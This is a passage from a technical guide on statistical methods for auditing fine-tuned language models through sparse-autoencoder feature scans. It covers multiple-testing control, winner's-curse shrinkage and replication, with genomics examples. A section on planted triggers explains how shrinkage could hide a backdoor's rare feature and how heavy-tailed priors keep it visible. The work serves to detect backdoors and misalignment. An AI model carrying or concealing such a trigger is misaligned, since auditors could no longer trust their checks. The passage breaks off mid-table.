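The Westfall–Young method uses the dependence in the data instead of preparing for the worst possible kind. It controls the family-wise error rate, and in a paired scan it works like this:

1. Calculate every feature's change on each document, and its z-score over all documents.
2. Shuffle the "before" and "after" labels within documents, making the same swaps for all features to preserve their correlations. Recalculate the z-scores and record only the largest absolute value.
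3. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and find the value that only 5 per cent of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Report the features whose real scores exceed it.
5. Remove those features, take the maxima of the remaining features from the same shuffles, and repeat until no new feature passes.

If many features are near-copies, their highest score is lower than it would be if the scores were independent, so the cut-off falls. The scan with 199 groups effectively contains 699 separate scores, one for each group and one for each changed feature. The first cut-off is about 3.97, compared with 5.03 for Bonferroni, and the repeated steps lower it to 3.84. The auditor finds about 280 of the 500 real changes, compared with 76 using Bonferroni.

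Westfall–Young resampling gains little when there are few tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite an experiment that measured how six treatments changed the weight of mouse uteri relative to a control. Resampling found three effects at a family-wise error rate of 5 per cent. Holm's method finds the same three from the p-values alone, and BH at an FDR of 5 per cent finds four.

The 5 per cent limit applies only to how often false reports occur. In the scan with groups, one unlucky result still adds 500 false features.

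### Removing what the features share

If one hidden influence moves thousands of scores, the auditor can try to estimate it and subtract it. Geneticists call a common version of this surrogate variable analysis. For a single influence, the model is

Δᵢⱼ = βᵢ + λᵢuⱼ + noise

where Δᵢⱼ is the change in feature i on document j and βᵢ is the change that the auditor wants to estimate. The shared influence has strength uⱼ on document j, and λᵢ is how strongly feature i responds to it. The auditor subtracts each feature's average change from its row of data and finds the pattern across documents that explains most of what remains. That pattern gives estimates of λᵢ and of how u varies from document to document.

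But it does not give ū, the average of u. Averaging the equation over documents leaves βᵢ + λᵢū, and the auditor cannot separate the two terms using the data alone. The auditor has to assume that most features that respond to the shared influence did not otherwise change. If so, the average changes, plotted against λ, should lie close to a line with slope ū, and the auditor subtracts that line.

Estimating a shared influence by ordinary least squares and subtracting it can remove the effect of training. Suppose 2,000 features respond equally to a shared influence, and training raised 1,500 of them by four standard errors. The average score across all 2,000 is then 3. Least squares estimates the shared influence as 3, and subtracting it shrinks the real changes from 4 to 1. The 500 unchanged features now have scores around −3, so many of them will look as if training suppressed them.

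Removing the largest shared pattern is riskiest when training has a broad effect. In Wang and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment, for example, several related persona features rose together, so removing that pattern might have removed the main finding.

Removing shared patterns is safer when the auditor estimates them only from control runs or benign fine-tunes, which lack the suspect change. Even so, the auditor should report the results with and without the subtraction and examine each removed pattern as a possible discovery. If two recipes differ in a recorded condition, such as the GPU type that confounded Chen and colleagues' results, it is better to rerun the comparison with that condition matched. Efron points out that permutation methods, such as shuffling, cannot detect influences that nobody recorded.

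### Testing clusters and subspaces

The group tests described earlier can also help with dependence, because they treat related features as one item. The auditor can cluster features by their directions, or by their correlations on separate text, instead of by meaning. Each cluster then gets one score, such as the average of its members' z-scores, and one p-value.

The p-value must allow for correlation within the cluster. Efron tested 15 genes involved in the development of killer T cells, whose z-scores averaged 0.842. Only one of 500 randomly chosen sets of 15 genes had a higher average, which gives p = 0.002. Shuffling whole patient samples, which preserves the correlations between genes, gave p = 0.048. An average correlation of about 0.2 within the set would be enough to explain the difference. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* (Gatti, Barry and colleagues, 2010) reports that most popular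 methods for testing sets of genes assumed that the genes within a set were independent, and uses over 200 datasets to show how much this matters.

The two p-values also test different hypotheses. Choosing random sets of features tests whether the cluster changed more than other features did, while shuffling documents tests whether it changed at all. After broad fine-tuning, almost every cluster may have changed at least a little, so shuffling documents would produce a very long list of clusters. Efron and Tibshirani proposed a compromise that shuffles whole samples but standardizes the cluster's average, in both the real data and each shuffle, by subtracting the mean of all z-scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

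A scan can have a low error rate when counted by groups but a high one when counted by features. If an auditor recognised the 199 groups in the example and applied BH at 10 per cent to the 699 separate scores, the scan would find about 493 of the 500 real changes and 14 false groups. Only 3 per cent of the reported tests would be false, but the 14 groups contain 7,000 features, so 93 per cent of the individual features on the list would be false. The auditor should therefore report and count groups, without claiming that every feature in a group changed.

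Near-duplicate latents can be treated as a subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of a few directions. The auditor projects each document's change in activations onto the subspace and calculates

T² = D × δᵀC⁻¹δ

where D is the number of documents, δ is the average projected change, and C is the covariance of the projected changes between documents. T² is the same however the dictionary divides the subspace into latents, which helps if the division varies between dictionaries trained with different seeds. It needs many more documents than the subspace has dimensions.

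### Evidence as betting scores

BH can also work under any dependence if the auditor replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a fair one-unit bet against the null hypothesis, so an e-value of 50 means the bet returned 50 times the stake.

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced the corresponding procedure, e-BH. The auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kα), and reports the top k features.

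*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) reproduces the proof. If the list has k entries, each false one contributes 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/m times its e-value. The false discovery proportion is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all m₀ unchanged features. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so their sum averages at most m₀, and the FDR is at most αm₀/m. This bound holds under any dependence between features, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages however the terms are related.

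The disadvantage is that the auditor has to choose the bets in advance. In the invented scan, the auditor could stake half a unit on an increase of 4 and half on a decrease of 4, which gives a feature with score z an e-value of (e^(4z − 8) + e^(−4z − 8))/2. With a target FDR of 10 per cent, e-BH reports about 189 features, no more than BY, even though the auditor guessed the size of the changes exactly. Betting on changes of 6 gives about 138 features, and betting on changes of 2 almost always gives none. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) also describes e-BH as conservative in practice, with an actual FDR often far below the target.

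E-values have an advantage when somebody picks an alarming entry from a list. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds for any set of S features whose e-values are all above m/(Sα), however the auditor chose them. In this scan, a single deception feature picked for any reason would need an e-value of a million, or a z-score of about 5.6 with the bets on 4. According to the same paper, e-BH can also remain valid when the analyst uses the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data, provided each feature has a running e-value that keeps its guarantee at any stopping time.

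If the scan with 199 groups of near-copies produces any false discoveries, it produces at least 500.

| Rule | Real changes found, of 500 | Scans with any false discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| BH, 10% | 330 | 1 in 6 |
| BY, 10% | 187 | 1 in 80 |
| e-BH, 10%, betting on changes of 4 | 188 | 1 in 70 |
| Westfall–Young, 5% | 280 | 1 in 40 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 76 | 1 in 10,000 |

Westfall–Young works best here among the stricter methods because it uses the data to account for groups of dependent features, but it needs enough independent documents or runs to shuffle.

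### Knockoffs

The knockoff method gives every feature an artificial counterpart that has no connection with the outcome. If a feature predicts the outcome better than its counterpart, that is evidence that the feature carries information of its own. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The outcome was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

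The autoencoder has 32,768 latents. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences through the model, kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, and constructed the twins from a normal distribution:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E

X holds the latents' activations after subtracting their means, with one row per sentence, and Σ is their covariance matrix. S is the identity matrix multiplied by a number s. E is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, which gives the twins the same covariances with one another as the originals have. Each twin also has the same covariance with every other original latent as its own original has. The covariance between a latent and its own twin is the latent's variance minus s.

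Enkhbayar then trained one classifier on all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Each latent's statistic W is the absolute size of its coefficient minus that of its twin. If a latent adds nothing to what the others reveal about sentiment, it and its twin are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The knockoff+ rule chooses the smallest threshold t for which

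(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and reports the latents with W ≥ t. At q = 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. The rule implies that at most 11 latents had W below −0.158. It can never report fewer than ten latents at this level without reporting none, because the numerator is at least 1.

The design deals with dependence directly, since the twins copy the correlations between latents. But its guarantee requires twins that match the full distribution of the originals, and Gaussian variables are a poor match for sparse activations. The latent with the third-highest W is active on only 5 per cent of the inputs, while its twin is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. A classifier might treat the two differently for that reason alone, and the signs of W would then no longer be fair coin tosses. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract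 that the guarantee relies on a Gaussian substitute, but later describes it as holding for any distribution. A simple test would be to shuffle the sentiment labels many times and count how often the method still reports any latents.

Selecting 512 latents by activity limits the result to 1.6 per cent of the dictionary and excludes latents that respond to rare but strongly emotional words. It doesn't bias the test, because the selection ignores sentiment. The twins are also random, and the experiment used only one seed, so nobody knows how many of the 129 would pass again with new twins. One remedy is to average e-values over many sets of twins. For each set, the auditor gives every reported latent an e-value of m divided by the numerator of the knockoff+ rule and gives the others zero. The auditor then applies e-BH to the averages.

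The supporting evidence on prediction is weak too. The paper reports 77.4 per cent accuracy, but on the same sentences used to train the classifier. It attributes this figure in one place to a classifier using only the selected latents, and in another to the classifier using all 512 and their twins.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious, but the second claim does not follow. A latent may represent place names perfectly and have nothing to do with sentiment. It may also carry sentiment information that another latent already supplies, or too little to detect with 4,096 sentences. Irrelevant latents should produce strongly negative values of W by chance, and the threshold depends on this, so these values are not evidence of misleading patterns, although the paper suggests they are.

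To use knockoffs in a scan for changes, the auditor would make model identity the outcome and ask which features help a classifier tell the two models apart. The two measurements from each document are not independent, so the auditor can toss a coin for each document and record either "after minus before" or "before minus after" for every feature. The coin's result becomes the label the classifier predicts, and each document supplies one row. Enkhbayar's version needs more rows than features, so scanning all 100,000 features would require more than 100,000 documents. Testing a thousand clusters would be more practical.

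A knockoff scan would also change the null hypothesis, because it tests whether a feature helps to identify the model when the classifier already has all the other features. If training strengthened two identical latents equally, neither would help once the classifier had the other, and the scan could miss both.

Near-duplicates also weaken the test for every other feature. The number s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If all features have unit variance and any two have a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is at most 0.01, so s is at most 0.02. Because the construction uses the same s for every feature, each one then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its twin. Telling a feature from its twin takes about fifty times as much data as if the two were uncorrelated. An auditor should therefore merge near-duplicates before making the twins, or use a construction that allows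 a different s for each feature.

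## Estimating how large each change is

Controlling an error rate limits how many reported features are false, but it doesn't show how much the real ones changed. The measured change for a reported feature is usually larger than its true change. A feature is reported when its true change plus noise passes the cut-off, so the list favours features whose noise pushed them further from zero. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. *The projack*, which describes a correction, notes that the bias can be extreme in genomics, where thresholds must account for thousands or even millions of tests.

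### The winner's curse in the invented scan

If a feature's z-scores centre on μ and the scan reports those above a cut-off c, the average reported z-score is

μ + φ(c − μ) / Φ(μ − c)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. In the invented scan, μ is 4 and the cut-off for BH at 10 per cent is 3.56, so the 335 or so real changes on the list have an average z-score of 4.54. They look 14 per cent larger than they are. Including the 37 unchanged features, the list as a whole overstates the average change by 24 per cent.

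| True change, in standard errors | Cut-off | Average size when reported | Exaggeration | Reported with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.56 | 4.54 | 1.14 times | Practically none |
| 4 | 5.03 (Bonferroni) | 5.55 | 1.39 times | Practically none |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.99 | 2 times | Practically none |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 3.8 | 19 times | 18% |

A stricter cut-off makes the exaggeration worse. In the third row, a reported z-score of about 4 could come from a true change of 4 standard errors or from a true change of 2 inflated by noise, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The last row covers the earlier case in which every feature called unchanged had really moved by a fifth of a standard error. About 47 of them would pass the cut-off, but their estimated sizes would be meaningless, and eight or nine would be reported as moving in the wrong direction.

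Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, name these two errors. The type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected type M (magnitude) error, is the average absolute size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect. For a single test at p < 0.05 with 80 per cent power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50 per cent, and sign errors become a problem below about 10 per cent.

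Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference was well under 1 point. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time and would exaggerate the effect 25-fold on average. The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the data. An auditor could get one from planted-behaviour models, whose training is known.

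Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the idea of a type S error is incoherent, because its probability is identical to an existing error rate for directional tests or to the false discovery rate. Lakens would rather teach critical effect sizes, the smallest estimates that can pass a test. In a reply published with the post, Gelman says the concepts are for understanding what happens when researchers select results by statistical significance, and that he seldom uses them because he seldom selects results that way. A scan always does, so the errors matter here whatever they are called. The critical effect size is also easy to apply to a scan. With a cut-off of 3.56, every reported change has an estimate of at least 3.56 standard errors in size, however small the true change is.

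### Why fold change favours rare features

Selection is most harmful when the scan measures some features more precisely than others. Suppose an auditor runs a million tokens through both models. One feature goes from 1 firing to 8, and another from 10,000 to 13,000. Statisticians usually put the ratio of the two counts, called the fold change, on a logarithmic scale. If the firings are independent, the standard error of the log₂ fold change is √(1/a + 1/b)/ln 2, where a and b are the two counts.

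| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firings per million, before and after | 1 and 8 | 10,000 and 13,000 |
| Measured fold change | 8 | 1.30 |
| Log₂ fold change | 3.00 | 0.379 |
| Standard error | 1.53 | 0.019 |
| z-score | 1.96 | 19.7 |
| Share kept after shrinkage | 3.7% | 99.6% |
| Shrunken fold change | 1.08 | 1.30 |

Ranking by fold change puts the rare feature far ahead, though the evidence that it changed barely reaches p = 0.05. If all eight firings came from one document, that evidence would be even weaker.

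The last two rows use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on its noise. Suppose that true log₂ fold changes across the dictionary follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The best estimate for a feature with measured change b and standard error s is then

b × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The table uses τ = 0.3, which means about two-thirds of features change by a factor of less than 1.23. The normal approximation is poor for a count of 1. Calculating directly from the counts gives the rare feature a shrunken fold change of 1.15 instead of 1.08, and about a one in four chance that its firing rate actually fell.

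The ranking depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true changes. If τ were above about 0.43, the rare feature would rank first even after shrinkage, because an eightfold rise would be less surprising. The auditor therefore has to estimate τ carefully, and should report an interval for each feature as well as a single number.

Adding a fixed number to every count is a simpler remedy, but the result depends on the number. Adding 10 gives the rare feature a fold change of 1.64 and leaves it in first place, while adding 50 gives 1.14 and drops it to second. Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, point out that this method accounts only for low counts. The method ignores sample size and the fact that some genes vary more than others with the same average count.

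### How DESeq2 shrinks fold changes

DESeq2 estimates the width of the distribution from the data, in three steps.

1. It estimates each gene's log fold change separately, without shrinkage.
2. It fits a normal distribution centred on zero to these estimates. To limit the influence of outliers, it finds the value that 95 per cent of the absolute changes fall below and divides it by 1.96 to get the standard deviation.
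3. It estimates each gene again, using this distribution as the prior (the assumed spread of true changes before looking at that gene), and keeps the most probable value.

Love and colleagues tested the result on 21 samples from two strains of mice. They split the samples into two halves, each with both strains. When they ranked genes by unshrunken fold change, the top 100 genes in each half had only 21 in common. Ranking by shrunken fold change raised the overlap to 81.

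The normal prior works less well when a few features changed a lot and most hardly moved. In the invented scan, 95 per cent of the absolute z-scores are below 2.00, so the prior's fitted standard deviation is 1.02 standard errors. Nearly all of this standard deviation is noise, because the method does not subtract noise from the observed spread. The formula then multiplies every estimate by 0.51. A feature with a z-score of 4 gets an estimate of 2.04 standard errors, although its true change is almost certainly 4.

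### Letting the data shape the prior

Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, replaces the single normal distribution with a flexible one. The method, adaptive shrinkage (available as the software package ashr), takes an estimate and a standard error for each feature. It assumes that true effects follow

g = π₀δ₀ + π₁N(0, σ₁²) + π₂N(0, σ₂²) + …

where δ₀ means an effect of exactly zero and the σs form a fixed grid from very small to very large. The software has to estimate only the weights, π₀, π₁ and so on. It chooses the weights that best explain the data, with a penalty that favours a large π₀ so as not to understate the false discovery rate. For 100,000 tests this takes about 20 seconds on a laptop. Each feature then gets a full range of plausible true changes, narrower or wider according to its standard error. These ranges remain valid after the auditor selects features from the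 same data, provided that the estimate of g is accurate.

From each range, the software calculates a local false sign rate, which is the probability of being wrong if forced to say whether the feature rose or fell:

lfsr = min[P(β ≥ 0), P(β ≤ 0)]

In Stephens's example, an effect has a 95 per cent chance of being negative, a 3 per cent chance of being zero and a 2 per cent chance of being positive. The local false sign rate is 5 per cent and the local false discovery rate is 3 per cent. The local false sign rate can never be lower than the local false discovery rate, because an effect of zero counts as an error under both.

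The local false sign rate suits a scan because training changes almost every feature slightly, which makes the probability of exactly zero change hard to interpret. It is also more stable than the local false discovery rate, which depends more heavily on π₀. Estimates of π₀ can be badly wrong because a feature that didn't change looks the same in the data as one that changed by a tiny amount. For a feature with a z-score of 0, the local false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on π₀, while the local false sign rate is at least one half if g is symmetric.

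Using standard errors also keeps badly measured features from making the results for other features less certain. In one of Stephens's simulations, half the measurements had ten times the standard error of the others. Including these noisy measurements made two standard methods' results for the precise measurements less certain, but hardly changed ashr's. Rare features in a dictionary could likewise make a scan's results for other features less certain.

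Tweedie's formula gives shrunken estimates without fitting g at all:

E(μ | z) = z + d/dz log p(z)

Here p(z) is the density of all the z-scores in the scan, μ is a feature's true change in standard errors, and the left-hand side is the expected value of μ given a measured z-score of z. Where the histogram falls steeply, noise has raised most features with a given score from lower values, so the formula subtracts a lot. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (2023) contrasts methods built on this formula with corrections that treat each genetic variant in isolation. The table applies the formula to the invented scan, using the true density.

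| Measured z-score | Normal prior | Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.53 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 3.06 | 4.00 |

Tweedie's formula shrinks weak scores heavily and strong ones only as far as 4, the true size of every real change in the invented scan. In practice, the auditor must estimate p(z) by fitting a smooth curve to the histogram of z-scores. Only about 11 features in the scan have z-scores above 6, so the curve's slope is uncertain there, and it would be almost impossible to estimate around a single feature at 12.

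### Standard errors from three runs

All these estimates depend on the standard errors, which are unreliable when the auditor is studying a training recipe and has only a few runs. With three runs of each recipe, the estimate of a feature's variance between runs has four degrees of freedom. By chance, about 1,750 of 100,000 features will have an estimated variance less than a tenth of the true one, which makes their t-statistics more than three times as large as the true variance would give.

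An ordinary t-test allows for this by requiring a very large t-statistic. To reach p = 0.0000005 with four degrees of freedom, a feature needs a t-statistic of about 59. The recipes would have to differ by 48 standard deviations, and few real changes are that large.

limma, a widely used genomics package, reduces the problem by assuming that features have broadly similar variances. As *Separate-channel analysis of two-channel microarrays* explains, it replaces each feature's variance s² with

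s̃² = (d₀s₀² + ds²) / (d₀ + d)

where d is the feature's own degrees of freedom and s₀² is a typical variance estimated from all features. The number d₀ is how many degrees of freedom that typical value is worth, and it is larger when features have similar variances. The test then uses d₀ + d degrees of freedom. *Comparison of small n statistical tests of differential expression applied to microarrays* describes three methods that share this formula but estimate d₀ and s₀² differently.

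Suppose d₀ is 16 and s₀² is 1. For one feature, the three runs per recipe happen to agree closely, so s² = 0.04, and the recipes differ by 1. The ordinary test gives t = 6.1 and p = 0.004. The moderated variance is (16 × 1 + 4 × 0.04)/20 = 0.81, which gives t = 1.4 and p = 0.19. For a feature with typical variance, moderation reduces the difference needed to reach p = 0.0000005 from 48 standard deviations to 6, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 7.3.

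Some features in a dictionary fire constantly and others hardly ever fire, so a single typical variance is unlikely to suit them all. DESeq2 handles the same problem in genes by fitting a curve of variability against activity and pulling each gene's estimated variability towards it. If a gene's estimate is far above the curve, DESeq2 leaves it unchanged, because lowering it could create a false positive. An auditor could fit a similar curve for features, using firing rate in place of gene activity.

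### How the assumptions can fail in a scan

DESeq2's shrinkage relies on most features barely changing, because it sets its prior from the observed changes. *aFold*, which presents a competing method, points out that if many genes change, the fitted prior becomes wide and flat, so DESeq2 shrinks estimates very little. After broad fine-tuning, an auditor could therefore find rare, noisy features back at the top of the list.

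**The prior assumes that changes centre on zero.** People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, so genes on it should be about 1.5 times as active as usual. *Transcription dosage compensation does not occur in Down syndrome* shows that some of these genes look as if the cell had turned them down to compensate for the extra copy, mainly because the prior shrinks estimates towards no change. In a scan, the same prior would understate the change in a group of related features that all rose. If every score has moved because the activations became longer, the auditor should correct the scale first. ashr can estimate the centre of the distribution instead of fixing it at zero.

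ashr assumes that small changes are more common than large ones, so that the distribution of true effects has a single peak. The invented scan breaks this assumption because its true changes are all either 0 or 4, but this is probably the least worrying of the failures. Stephens tested a two-peaked case and found that ashr somewhat underestimated the error rates, with less effect on the sign rate. In a later benchmark, *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology*, breaking the assumption raised the false discovery rate only slightly.

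**ashr assumes that the size of a change does not depend on its standard error.** It therefore gives less weight to imprecise measurements. But rare features, which are measured less precisely, may have larger true fold changes. Stephens allows for this by modelling β/s^α instead of β, where β is the true effect and s is the standard error of its estimate, and estimating α from the data. With α = 1, the normal version of ashr ranks features in the same order as their p-values.

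**Shrinkage assumes that the standard errors are correct.** If they are half as large as they should be, the z-scores of unchanged features have a standard deviation of 2. A method that fits a normal prior and subtracts the expected noise variance of 1 will then estimate the variance of the true changes as 4 − 1 = 3. It will multiply every estimate by three-quarters, so pure noise with a z-score of 4 will be reported as a change of 3 standard errors. Pseudoreplication would therefore make shrinkage unreliable as well as the tests. Stephens also warns that unmeasured influences shared by many tests could do more harm with ashr than with other methods, because ashr is less conservative.

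### Could shrinkage hide a planted trigger?

A backdoor might strongly affect one feature that fires only when a rare trigger appears. Shrinkage treats a large change in a rare feature as probable noise, so it could remove the change an audit is meant to find.

Suppose the trigger feature goes from 1 firing per million tokens to 20. If the firings are independent, an exact test gives p = 0.00002, which would easily pass the BH cut-off in the invented scan. An estimate calculated from the counts with a normal prior of width 0.3 shrinks the twentyfold rise to a factor of 1.4. About 11 per cent of features, or some 10,700, have true changes larger than that and could rank above the trigger feature.

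The usual solution is a prior with heavier tails, which treats very large changes as rare but possible. In the slides for *Adaptive priors for estimating effect size with genomic data*, Love lists ashr and a later package, apeglm, as alternatives to DESeq2's thin-tailed normal prior. apeglm uses a Cauchy prior, whose tails fall off slowly.

For example, if 999 in 1,000 features follow the same normal prior and the remaining one follows a normal prior ten times as wide, the trigger's estimate rises from a factor of 1.4 to more than 5. The estimate for the feature that went from 1 firing to 8 is still only about 1.16, because its evidence is too weak to suggest that it belongs to the wide group.

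But if the auditor estimates the share of large changes from the scan, an isolated trigger is almost the only evidence that such changes exist. With a share of one in 100,000, the trigger's estimate falls back to about 1.4. A feature with stronger evidence, such as one that went from 1 firing to 60, would still have an estimate of about 40 at that share, compared with 2.2 under the normal prior. For weaker triggers, the auditor should set a minimum weight for large changes before the scan, perhaps based on models with planted backdoors. Listing rare features separately by exact p-value also helps, because they are then not ranked against common ones by size.

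Shrunken estimates are unsuitable for showing that nothing important changed, because a prior centred on zero already assumes that changes are small. Love and colleagues make the same point about genes, and DESeq2 requires users to switch the prior off when testing whether a gene's change is small.

### The dispute over ranking genes

Geneticists argued for years about whether to rank genes by fold change or by p-value. Both sides used data from the MicroArray Quality Control project, which sent the same two RNA samples, one from human brain and one a standard reference mixture, to laboratories using five types of commercial instrument. Each type was used at three sites, and each site measured each sample five times.

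Shi, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared lists of changed genes from different sites. When they ranked genes by fold change, about 90 per cent of the listed genes matched between sites for most instruments, even on lists of only 20 genes. When they ranked by p-value from a simple t-test, the overlap was 20 to 40 per cent for lists of up to 100 genes. They recommend removing genes that fail a lenient p-value cut-off, then ranking the rest by fold change.

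p-values vary so much because the t-statistic divides by a noise estimate from a few samples. Shi and colleagues work through a gene with a true fourfold change and typical noise. Over repeated experiments with five samples per group, its measured fold change would usually fall between 3.5 and 4.5. Its t-statistic would range from about 9 to 37, and its p-value from 0.00001 to 0.0000000003. Its place in a ranking by p-value is therefore partly a matter of luck, even though every one of those p-values is convincing. The statistic that Tusher and colleagues developed for noisy genes gave much better overlap than the simple t-test, and came close to fold change without exceeding it.

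Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, had already objected that overlap does not measure accuracy. They compared the top 100 genes from two types of instrument and found 14 in common when the genes were ranked by p-value and 64 when they were ranked by fold change. But the 86 unmatched genes in the p-value lists had all changed at least 8.5-fold, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹. These changes were real, and the lists differed only because there were thousands of real changes to choose from. Overlap would also reach 100 per cent if every gene were selected. Chen and colleagues add that when a treatment has no effect, a fold-change cut-off with a lenient p-value filter can produce a list made up entirely of false positives.

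That objection matters more for audits than for the project's data. The two RNA samples were extremely different and the repeats measured only technical noise, so almost any large fold change was real. Raw fold change did much worse on the two mouse strains in the DESeq2 test. A lightly fine-tuned model and its parent are probably more like the two strains than the two RNA samples. High overlap could also come from a shared bias, as when the auditor repeated the invented scan with the same faulty dictionary.

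### Which ranking to report

The published model scans described earlier rank features by raw differences, cosines or attribution scores, without adjusting for how precisely each feature was measured. This adjustment is routine in genomics. For example, *Enhancing inference of differential gene expression in metatranscriptomes from human microbial communities* (2026) uses DESeq2 for its tests and ashr's priors for its fold changes.

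Shrunken size is the best way to rank features for a steering shortlist, because a large change is more likely to matter than a tiny one measured precisely. The auditor should use a heavy-tailed prior for the shrinkage and drop features with a high local false sign rate. This follows Shi and colleagues' advice to put size first, while helping to keep rare features with noisy estimates off the list.

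A claim that a particular feature changed needs a p-value, preferably from a test against a minimum change, corrected for multiple testing as described earlier. For a claim that the feature rose or fell, the local false sign rate is a more direct measure of the evidence. Any published size should be the shrunken estimate with its interval, because the raw estimate is subject to the winner's curse.

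Auditors searching for triggers need the separate list of rare features ranked by exact p-value, and those claiming that nothing changed need unshrunken estimates with their upper limits. If an audit publishes each feature's two firing counts, raw change and standard error, other people can produce any of these rankings, including with a different prior.

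## Replicating flagged features

Publishing every measurement lets other people recalculate a ranking, but only from the same data. To find out whether a flagged feature really changed, researchers have to look for the change again in data that wasn't used to flag it. Geneticists made this a standard requirement after many of their published discoveries failed to replicate.

### How candidate-gene studies failed

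In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene that seems relevant to a disease and test whether people with the disease carry one version of it more often. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues, 2002) found more than 600 reported associations with common diseases. Of the 166 that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. Yet well over half of the other 160 had replicated at least once, so a single replication was weak evidence. If ten teams test a false association at p < 0.05, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will find it.

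Research on depression had the same problem. Between 1991 and 2016, researchers published at least ten studies on each of 18 genes that they thought might affect it. In 2019 geneticists retested these genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using a preregistered analysis plan. Earlier work on 16 of the genes had concentrated on one variant each, so they tested those 16 variants against eight measures of depression. One variant passed the threshold of 0.05/16 on one measure, and each copy of it changed the severity score by less than 2 per cent. Detecting an effect that small would take over 100,000 people. In an earlier review of 103 candidate-gene studies that also considered people's environment, the median sample was 345.

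A failed replication is informative only if the test had a good chance of detecting a real effect. The geneticists' new samples were large enough to give a near-certain chance of detecting effects of the size usually reported before, so finding almost nothing was strong evidence against the earlier claims. The geneticists also retested 16 findings from newer, genome-wide research. These effects were so small that the median chance of detecting one was 14 per cent. Three findings passed, which was within the two to seven the geneticists had expected.

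### Which part of the reform did which work

Genome-wide association studies test variants across the whole genome, where earlier studies tested genes that researchers thought were promising. The usual threshold is p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains as 0.05 divided by a million independent tests. A million is the estimated number of independent tests needed to cover the common variants in people of European descent. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, checked the threshold by shuffling labels in real British data and got a similar value, 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

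The threshold can also come from prior odds. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* reconstructs the argument behind an influential 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium. The consortium assumed that one variant in 100,000 was real and that its tests would detect half of the real ones, and it wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported association was true:

(1/100,000 × 0.5) / α = 10, so α = 5 × 10⁻⁷

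It reported 21 associations, and later studies replicated virtually all of them. This suggests that the strict threshold and samples large enough to meet it were the main protection against chance findings. *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability* (2017) supports the same conclusion. In 39 well-reported studies that retested 707 associations in people of similar ancestry, 457 replicated, compared with 458 expected after correcting for the winner's curse. Most of the other 250 probably failed because the second samples were too small.

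Replication in separate samples protects against errors that a significance threshold cannot remove. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, warned that very small p-values can come from technical faults that affect patients and healthy people differently. A new sample can expose a fault that affected only the original study. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, add that even consistent replication may not rule out false associations caused by a bias that many studies share.

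An auditor should apply the consortium's reasoning rather than copy its threshold for the genome. In the invented scan, the prior odds that a feature changed are 1 to 199, so the consortium's calculation gives α = 0.00025, which is 5,000 times as lenient as the genome threshold.

### Levels of replication

The working group said that a replication should find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, for the same variant or a near-perfect proxy, in a sample large enough to detect it. It gave the gene DTNBP1 as a warning. One team linked the gene to schizophrenia and others appeared to confirm the link, but each team had reported a different risk variant, so it was hard to tell whether the results agreed. By the same standard, a second scan does not replicate the first if the two flag different deception features.

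An auditor can repeat a scan in several ways, each of which guards against a different mistake.

| What the auditor changes | Error it can expose | Error that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same source | Chance differences in the sampled text | Peculiarities of that source |
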